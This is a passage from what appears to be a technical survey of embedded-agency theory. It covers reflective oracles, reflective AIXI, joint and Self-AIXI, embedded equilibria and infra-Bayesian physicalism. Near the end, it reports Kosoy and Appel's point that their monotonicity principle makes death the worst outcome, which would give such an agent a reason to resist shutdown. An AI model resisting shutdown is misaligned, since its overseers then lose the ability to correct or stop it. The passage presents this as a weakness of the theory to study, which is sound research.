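The third rule deals with a program that queries the oracle about its own output and does the opposite. Suppose it queries whether its chance of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If that chance were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the chance must be exactly 1/2, and the oracle must answer yes half the time. If the threshold is 0.8 instead, the oracle must answer yes a fifth of the time, and the program outputs 1 with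 probability 0.8. A logical inductor's price for a similar self-defeating sentence also settles at the threshold.

A program can use the oracle to find a probability to any accuracy, because each question halves the range of possible values. Ten questions narrow the range to a width of about a thousandth. But no number of questions can establish that a probability is exactly 1/2, and this limit prevents the paradox.

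The oracle's answers are less constrained for programs that may run forever. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle may treat its chance of outputting 1 as any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5. We therefore can't use the oracle to find out which programs halt. If a program runs another program and outputs 1 when that one stops, the oracle may answer as though the output were 1 even if the other program never stops.

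### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist using an infinite table. It lists the chance that each program outputs 1 and the chance that the oracle answers yes to each question. We can revise any such table in two ways.

1. Recalculate each program's chance by following the program for one step. If the step is a fair coin toss, the new chance is the average of the chances after heads and after tails. If the step consults the oracle, the average uses the table's chance of a yes.
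2. Recalculate each answer from the program's chance in the table. The chance of a yes becomes 1 if the program's chance is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, any value is allowed.

A table describes a reflective oracle if revising it can leave it unchanged. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as extended by Ky Fan to infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that such a table exists.

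The contrarian program shows why the proof needs random answers. Let q be the chance that the oracle answers yes. If q is below 1/2, the program usually outputs 1, so the revised chance is 1. If q is above 1/2, the revised chance is 0. Without randomizing, the oracle can only have q = 0 or q = 1, and revision turns each into the other. Allowing random answers fills in the drop from 1 to 0 at q = 1/2 with every value in between. One of those values is 1/2, so q = 1/2 can stay the same under revision.

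An agent can choose between two actions, 0 and 1, by asking the oracle a single question. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the actions' expected utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks whether that probability is greater than 1/2. If u₁ is 0.6 and u₀ is 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes action 1. If the utilities are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer either way, but both actions are equally good. The agent therefore never has to find out whether two actions are exactly tied, which was the step that made AIXI so hard to compute.

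Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium in a one-round game. In matching pennies, the oracle's random answers make each player show heads half the time. The theory needs no special rules for the other players, because each is another program in the environment.

Conversely, every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road and crash unless they choose the same side. Both keep left under one oracle and right under another. The drivers avoid a crash partly because they consult the same oracle, whose answers already determine which side they choose.

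### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues use the oracle to build reflective AIXI, a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses can include agents like itself. The construction has four steps.

1. Fix a reflective oracle, and list every program that may toss coins and consult it. Where a program might run forever, the oracle's answers supply the missing probability, so each program defines a complete environment.
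2. Give every environment a positive prior weight, for example by favouring short programs as Solomonoff did. A program with access to the oracle can compute the resulting mixture, so the mixture is itself on the list.
3. Calculate the value of each action under the mixture. Distant rewards count for very little, so a program can do this to any accuracy by looking far enough ahead. It then compares the actions by asking the oracle, as above.
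4. The best response to the mixture is therefore also a program with access to the oracle. Combine it with any computable game, and the result is again an environment on the list.

Ordinary AIXI fails at the second step because Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no computer program can compute a mixture of all computable environments. With a reflective oracle, a program can still query the mixture's prediction and do the opposite, but this no longer defeats the mixture. If the program has a prior weight of one in a million, the mixture loses at most 20 bits to it in expected total logarithmic score. Whenever the mixture's forecast differs from 1/2, the program outputs the less likely bit with certainty and the mixture loses more than one bit, so this happens fewer than 20 times on average. In every other round the forecast is exactly 1/2, and over time the program's output comes to resemble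 fair coin tosses.

### From good predictions to equilibrium

The convergence results depend on whether the players know the game. For known repeated games, Leike and colleagues appealed to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the earlier paper had not fully stated or proved this case. They supplied the missing construction, a mixture of all the oracle-using strategies that is itself an oracle-using strategy. When each player uses this mixture as its belief about every opponent, the players almost surely come to play much as they would in an approximate equilibrium, even if they do not know that their opponents are Bayesian.

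In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. The oracle supplies this randomness when two actions are tied. A Bayesian agent always has a deterministic best response, but such responses may lie outside the class.

Wyeth and colleagues also explain why Nachbar's theorem does not apply. One version of the theorem assumes that for every random strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class always picks an action that the random one has a real chance of picking. They describe a strategy that breaks this assumption. In round t, it uses the oracle to predict what the t-th program on the list is likely to do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic program is on the list, so the strategy is certain to act differently from each of them in at least one round.

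Foster and Young's theorem also remains true, because it concerns payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range. Programs can produce only countably many payoffs, so a random draw has probability zero of being one of them. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle's freedom over programs that run forever lets it influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This is consistent, but the result is delicate because convergence in matching pennies depends on exact ties that only the oracle can produce.

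Bayesian agents that don't know the game they are playing can play badly even if their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Alice keeps playing heads, heads, tails and Bob always plays heads, so Alice wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but neither ever does, because each has a dogmatic prior like the one described earlier for AIXI.

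Thompson sampling avoids the problem by forcing the players to explore. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis long enough to collect most of the policy's value, and then draws again. For example, if each round counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, all but 1 per cent of the remaining value falls within the next 459 rounds. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player does this in any computable game, the probability that each is playing almost a best response approaches one. In Wyeth and colleagues' version, the players need not know at the start that they have opponents.

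Both theorems hold only in the limit and don't bound how long the players take to predict well. The agents also learn only about situations that arise, so they may be wrong about how an opponent would react to a move that nobody makes. Thompson sampling, like BayesExp, can count as nearly optimal even after it has led the agent into a trap. Players can also reach an equilibrium and still do badly, since permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

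### Finding an oracle by trial and error

The existence proof gives no way to calculate an oracle's answers. Leike and colleagues therefore describe a search that converges to one.

1. Put all possible questions in a numbered list. At stage k, work with a table that gives the chance of a yes for each of the first k questions, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k).
2. Check the table by running the programs in those questions for k steps, using the table in place of the oracle and allowing for rounding errors. Reject the table if an answer contradicts what the programs do.
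3. If the table passes, extend it to the next question and refine the old entries slightly. If no extension passes, go back and try a different table.

The search can always continue, because rounding off a true reflective oracle gives a table that passes at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search returns to it only finitely often, and every entry eventually converges. But nobody can tell whether the search will have to go back again, so the oracle it finds is only limit-computable. The method is also too slow to use, since there are about 10³⁰ possible tables for the first ten questions alone. Wyeth and colleagues extend the proof to oracles for programs with more than two possible outputs, which lets different players have different sets of actions.

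The result is consistent with Sterkenburg's conclusion that no prediction method is universal, because the class contains every computable environment and some non-computable ones, but not every limit-computable one.

### Does this solve the problem?

Leike and colleagues prove that the class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class, and that some version of the class is limit-computable. This is what they mean by calling their result a formal solution.

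Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" theory of embedded agency. A reflective AIXI agent can include equally powerful agents among its hypotheses, and it has an anytime algorithm, which no one has shown for exact AIXI. However, a version of AIXI that accepts nearly optimal actions is also limit-computable, so the computational advantage is smaller than it sounds. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI's lack of computational limits a serious weakness and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat its own self-improvement. In Leike and colleagues' set-up, each agent still affects the game only through its actions, and nothing in the game can damage or rewrite it. Meulemans and colleagues use the same oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else.

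Kosoy and Pathak regard the problem as open despite progress with reflective oracles, because they want a class that is "general and natural" and contains its own learner. They do not define "natural". Elsewhere in the paper, they require learners to be efficient in both computing time and regret, and the reflective-oracle results guarantee neither. Their alternative is the robust bandit, and the essay *Fixed points in mortal population games* likewise suggests infra-Bayesianism as a possible solution. But the hypotheses in a robust bandit cannot describe how an opponent reacts over time.

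The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a solution should provide. Reflective oracles show that a large class of learners that predict one another is logically possible, but they do not provide a learner that anyone could run.

The proofs also assume that all players consult the same oracle, a difficulty that unlimited computing power would not remove. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for players in general, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Emmy, the embedded agent, has no reason to share an oracle with a rival that someone else built. If their oracles differ, each agent's best responses may again lie outside the class the other considers.

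## Agents that model their own actions and their place in the world

Several theories include the agent's own behaviour in its world model, but they differ in whether that model can represent damage to the agent or a change to its program. Nothing in reflective AIXI's world can damage or rewrite the program that chooses its actions, whereas Emmy, the embedded agent, is vulnerable to both.

### One prior for actions and percepts

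AIXI uses the universal prior to predict its percepts (observations and rewards), but takes its actions as given. The most direct fix is to predict both actions and percepts with the same prior. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI, and say that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

1. Treat the alternating record of actions and percepts as one sequence. The hypotheses are programs that generate the whole sequence.
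2. Predict the next percept by conditioning on the whole record, including the action under consideration.
3. Choose the actions with the highest expected reward under these predictions.

AIXI weights its hypotheses only by how well they predict percepts, whereas joint AIXI also weights them by how well they predict the agent's own actions. This can harm learning even in a simple world where the agent outputs a bit at each step and receives the same bit back as its reward. AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. But Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's prior gives to the correct percepts shrinks to zero. No program can generate such a sequence, because the whole record of actions and percepts would then be computable and Solomonoff's guarantee would apply.

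The failure comes from the leak described earlier, which lets the universal prior's probabilities for the next bit add up to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the agent rescales these probabilities to add up to one, its forecasts converge to the truth in any deterministic computable world, whatever actions it takes. In the copying world, therefore, the original prior keeps giving too much probability to the record ending, rather than to the wrong bit. If it gives 0.7 to the right bit and 0.001 to the wrong one, rescaling raises the right bit's probability to about 0.999.

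Wyeth and Hutter think rescaling is unlikely to work in worlds with real randomness, but this is still an open problem. They also describe a variant that keeps the joint hypotheses but weights them only by how well they predicted percepts. This variant gives the correct percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability AIXI gives them, so it learns the copying world.

The negative theorem assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter make this assumption because joint AIXI's own policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so no learning guarantee covers the actions it would choose. Joint AIXI may never choose the harmful actions. In the copying world, an agent that settled on always outputting 1 would earn the most reward and produce a record that is easy to learn with the prior. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI behaves well when it follows its own policy.

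### Planning one step and predicting the rest

Joint AIXI predicts its own actions but, like AIXI, plans by searching through every possible future. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses its self-predictions to plan. It keeps one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. For each action it could take now, it uses these mixtures to predict how it would act afterwards and what would happen, and it takes the action with the best predicted result.

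An agent that uses a self-model to predict its own actions can gradually develop long-range planning. Once the self-model has learned that the agent plans one step ahead, the predicted future already includes one step of planning, and the current choice adds another. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions.

One assumption is that the agent's actual policy is among the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues did not construct a class of policies with this property, but later researchers did so using reflective oracles. Another assumption is that the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent expects from its own future behaviour is not much larger after an unusual action than after its usual ones. Meulemans and colleagues show that mixtures based on Solomonoff's prior violate this condition. They get around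 this by having the agent look further ahead as time passes.

Self-AIXI has separate mixtures over policies and environments. It updates the first only on its actions and the second only on its percepts, so it is still a dualistic agent even though it models itself.

### Hypotheses about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Each hypothesis in their framework, called a universe, is a single probability distribution over everything the agent does and perceives. After each step, the agent uses both its action and its percept to update the weights it gives these hypotheses, so its own actions can be evidence about the world outside it.

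Suppose a robot and its neighbour come from the same factory, which makes only cautious robots or only bold ones. The robot does not know which kind it is, so its prior gives probability 1/2 to "both cautious" and 1/2 to "both bold". When it notices itself acting cautiously, it becomes certain that its neighbour is cautious too. If it instead treated the two robots' types as independent, it would give each of the four combinations probability 1/4, and its own caution would give it no information about the neighbour. Its total logarithmic loss from predicting both robots' behaviour would then be two bits, compared with one bit under the original prior.

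Meulemans and colleagues measure this link by

log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν))]

where w is the prior weight, π is the agent's policy and ν is its environment, including other agents. For the two robots this is log₂ (0.5 / 0.25), or one bit. They prove that linked beliefs never predict worse on average, if the average weights each universe by the linked prior. In a universe where the apparent similarity is absent, linked beliefs can take longer to reach the truth. Solomonoff's prior always links the agent to its environment, because a program that describes two similar agents can use the same code for both.

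An agent that treats its actions as evidence follows evidential decision theory, whereas causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential approach partly because it allows new forms of cooperation and partly because current AI models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities. A well-known risk is that an agent whose prior links carrying an umbrella with rain may leave its umbrella at home because it treats doing so as evidence of dry weather. Looking at the sky first would usually prevent this mistake, but the agent may have to act before it can look.

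The agent also needs a probability for the results of actions it never takes. Demski and Garrabrant showed that calculating this probability can involve dividing zero by zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the mixture to give every possible history a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random satisfies this requirement.

If the mixture also gives the true universe a positive weight, the agent's predictions of its own actions and of its percepts converge to the true probabilities. This form of realizability is unusually hard to arrange because the true universe contains the agent. The agent's behaviour depends on its prior, so changing the prior to include the true universe can change that universe. Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem in two ways, one using reflective oracles and the other using a reflective universal inductor, a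 universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult. They prove that such a predictor exists, but the proof does not make it possible to run one.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows how linked beliefs change behaviour. An agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself, and the two choose at the same time. The table gives the agent's reward.

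| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the agent thinks the other player will cooperate with probability p, whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so defecting is always better by one point. But an agent that is certain its copy will make the same choice expects 2 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

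An agent may be unsure whether it faces a copy of itself. Cooperating gains one point against a copy and loses one point otherwise, so if the probability of a copy is c, the average gain is 2c − 1. The agent therefore cooperates when c is above 1/2.

Meulemans and colleagues show how two real copies can learn this over many rounds. Both start with the same prior and care only about the current round. Suppose each assigns a 10 per cent probability to facing a copy and 90 per cent to facing a player whose policy was drawn independently from a known list. Five per cent of the policies on the list defect for as long as the opponent does, and each round of mutual defection rules out half of the other policies that still fit the record.

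| Mutual defections so far | Share of listed policies that still fit | Probability of a copy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 52.5% | 17% | Defect |
| 2 | 28.8% | 28% | Defect |
| 3 | 16.9% | 40% | Defect |
| 4 | 10.9% | 50.4% | Cooperate |

The two agents cooperate from the fifth round onwards. If 20 per cent of the listed policies were permanent defectors, the probability that the other agent is a copy would never exceed 36 per cent, and both agents would defect forever. The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior that favours simple hypotheses makes cooperation more likely, because describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different agents of similar complexity.

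Meulemans and colleagues point out that a dualistic agent would also start cooperating under the same condition if it gave enough weight to an environment that copies its current move, so the result does not strictly require embedding. Such an agent would be wrong about causation, since the other player chooses independently, but no observation in the game would reveal the mistake. The embedded framework mainly contributes a better reason to give weight to the possibility that the two players' moves will match.

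### What embedded agents converge to

Meulemans and colleagues propose the embedded equilibrium as an alternative to the Nash equilibrium. In an embedded equilibrium, a change in one player's strategy may be evidence that the other players' strategies differ too. A distribution over possible universes, which all players know, determines what each change indicates. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium if their strategies always match under this distribution. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player uses its own beliefs about what a change indicates, and these beliefs must agree with what actually happens in the game.

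The convergence theorems assume that each agent's mixture includes the true universe and gives every history a positive probability, and that each agent plays an exact best response to its mixture.

- In an infinitely repeated game where players see every move and know their own rewards, play comes as close as desired to a subjective embedded equilibrium.
- If all players in such a game also have the same mixture, play comes close to an embedded equilibrium.
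- In general environments, where players may have private observations and unknown rewards, they converge only to a weaker form of subjective equilibrium that allows for correlated private information.

Copies of one program could plausibly have the same mixture, but it is not plausible that Emmy and a rival built by someone else would. The guarantee for general environments is also weak, because Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, two robots could stand still forever if each had a dogmatic prior like the one described earlier for AIXI. The agents need to explore, but no one yet knows how to make them do so safely when their beliefs are linked.

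### A button that rewrites the agent

A small example tests what these agents can represent. A robot has 11 rounds left. Working earns one point a round and idling earns nothing. In the current round, it can instead press a button that earns three points and replaces its program with one that idles forever. Suppose the robot has good evidence of what the button does and expects to keep working if it doesn't press the button.

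| How the robot treats its later actions | Value of pressing | Value of working |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses them | 3 + 10 = 13 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| It predicts them | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

Joint AIXI and the embedded agent in the convergence theorems just listed both treat their later actions as choices. Their hypotheses can describe the replacement, because a universe in which the robot idles after pressing the button is another pattern of actions. But when these agents plan, they discard their predictions of their own actions and search for the best ones. If such an agent considers working after pressing the button, it treats that work as evidence that the button did not replace its program. It therefore presses the button expecting 13 points, but gets three.

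An agent that plans only its next action and predicts its later ones avoids this mistake if its self-model is right. Self-AIXI can consider the possibility that it will work until the button is pressed and idle afterwards. But it learns about its policy only from its own actions, so watching the button ruin other robots would not make it expect the same for itself. The embedded agents described by Meulemans and colleagues also plan one step at a time, but they link their beliefs about themselves to their beliefs about the world, so they could learn from what happened to the other robots before pressing the button.

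Even these agents represent damage only through its effects on their actions. The theory assumes that the agent remembers its history perfectly and updates exactly by Bayes' rule, and none of the agent's hypotheses describes the machinery that does this. The equilibrium theorems also assume that every agent follows its planning rule forever, so they don't cover a robot that the press has damaged.

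### The missing link between physics and pixels

All these hypotheses describe the world as a stream of actions and percepts, but the laws of physics have no terms for cameras or motors. To predict its percepts from physics, an agent must add bridge rules that translate the state of the universe into what its camera shows, and translate its motor commands into physical events. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, suspect that these rules take more bits to describe than the laws of physics do. If so, a preference for short hypotheses would favour simple physics much less.

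One reply is that Solomonoff's predictor loses at most as many bits as the bridge rules contain, perhaps a few thousand. Kosoy and Appel answer that when an agent must act, the time it needs can grow much faster than the length of the description. For example, an agent rewarded only for entering the correct 20-bit password needs about half a million attempts on average.

Bridge rules also make strange hypotheses look reasonable. In her 2022 interview with Filan, Kosoy gave the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. The AI might consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel turns black. This exception is simple to describe in terms of the AI's percepts. If it takes ten extra bits, the hypothesis gets about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics. Describing the same exception in physical terms would take many more bits, because nothing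 about this camera is physically special and the description would have to pick it out from the rest of the universe.

The problem also strengthens the worry about hypotheses with inhabitants. Beings in a simulated universe could write their predictions somewhere that is easy to describe, while a hypothesis that describes our world directly has to specify a camera on Earth. If this made their hypothesis 100 bits shorter, it would start with about 10³⁰ times more weight.

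### Where is my program running?

Kosoy and Appel's solution is to describe the universe from no one's point of view and have the agent look for itself in the description. The method has four steps.

1. Each hypothesis covers two things together, the physical history of the universe and the output of every program on a list. It is a generalized credal set, so it can leave some of these outputs open.
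2. A calculation called the bridge transform works out which programs the universe runs. A program counts as running if the physical world would look different had its output been different.
3. The agent knows its own source code and checks on which inputs the universe runs it. An input is a history of actions and percepts, so these are the histories that the hypothesis predicts it will experience.
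4. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which its program's outputs agree with that policy, and finds the worst expected loss among them. It chooses the policy for which this loss is smallest.

Suppose a lamp is lit 90 per cent of the time if a program outputs 1 and 20 per cent of the time if it outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "lit" and 0.1 for "unlit", or 0.3 in total. The bridge transform then assigns a probability of at least 0.7 to the program running. If the lamp behaved the same way in both cases, nothing in the physical description would show that the program was running.

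The same test predicts what an agent will see. Suppose the agent's program could respond to seeing a red room by raising either its left or its right hand. If the physical world would differ depending on which hand the program raised for that input, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent needs no separate rule to connect the room to its camera.

The method works only if the agent leaves open what programs will output. An agent that is certain what 2 + 2 equals cannot consider how the world would look if the answer were different. Kosoy explains in the comments on the post that, with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, nearly every program would count as always running.

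The number of copies of a program makes no difference. Kosoy defends this with the example of a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. If two separate servers running an AI count as two copies, it is unclear whether this computer, running the same AI, contains one copy or two.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism can directly represent an agent's destruction as the point after which its program's outputs no longer affect the physical world. Kosoy treats modification as a kind of destruction, because a different program then runs in the agent's place. In the button example, the agent's hypotheses can therefore include one in which nothing after the press depends on what the old program would have done. An agent that cares only about its own experiences assumes the worst possible continuation after its destruction, which here is ten rounds without reward. It values pressing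 at 3 points and working at 11, so it works.

Partial damage is harder for the theory to handle. When the agent evaluates a policy, it takes responsibility only for choices based on real memories. Its program must have run at each earlier point and acted as it remembers, and the computer it uses must have given correct answers. Kosoy and Appel impose these conditions because an agent that cannot trust its memory cannot learn. If someone gave Emmy false memories, the theory could describe her condition, but its rule for choosing a policy would ignore what she did in that state.

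### Why death must be the worst outcome

An agent using the bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. A physical description in terms of atoms might omit something smaller that runs the program, so the agent has to allow for a more detailed description. Because the agent plans for the worst case, if it wanted a program not to run, it would always have to assume that the program was running. The agent therefore can't have goals under which running an additional program is a loss. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle.

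In Kosoy's example, an agent cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. No outcome can be worse than having neither experience, and none can be better than the universe running both. More generally, no world can be worse than an empty one. It also follows that, for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, extra copies of itself can never do harm and death is the worst outcome. Kosoy and Appel note that this would give such an agent a reason to resist being shut down.

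People have other preferences, since they can imagine lives worse than death and worlds worse than no world at all. Kosoy and Appel offer four possible responses, starting with the one they find most plausible.

1. Humans do not reason as pure physicalists, because evolution gave them no need to. Describing their preferences would take a separate theory of dualistic agents in a physical universe.
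2. Something is wrong with the mathematics. The easiest repair would stop the theory from staying consistent when an agent moves to a more detailed physical description, and they expect this to harm learning.
3. No agent can be certain that death is the end. If it gives some probability to surviving in another form, it can rank death above the worst outcome.
4. The principle is correct, and people should accept its odd consequences.

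A year later Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". The second response seems at least as plausible as the first. A theory of how an agent locates itself in the world should not by itself restrict what the agent may want, and here the restriction comes from combining one-sided evidence about programs with worst-case planning.

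The theory also lacks the learning guarantees that motivated infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Appel prove many properties of the bridge transform for finite sets of programs and physical states, but no regret bounds. Kosoy told Filan that simple regret bounds should be possible when an agent can run an experiment, without any loss, that reveals which universe it is in. AIXI also has no obvious physicalist version, because an uncomputable agent has no finite source code to look for.

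### Bits on a tape

Infra-Bayesian physicalism still assumes that the agent's source code never changes. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring go further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), which describes several degrees of embedding. At the extreme, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The theory then needs no special account of how the agent can be damaged or rewritten, because the machine can change the agent's bits like any others.

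The drawback is that very little distinguishes the agent from everything else on the tape. Wyeth and Hutter think this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Kosoy said in 2022 that the approach had problems and "did not really take off". A learning guarantee normally describes what an agent will achieve if it keeps following some rule. If the world can replace the rule at any step, the guarantee needs a further assumption about how often and in what ways that happens.
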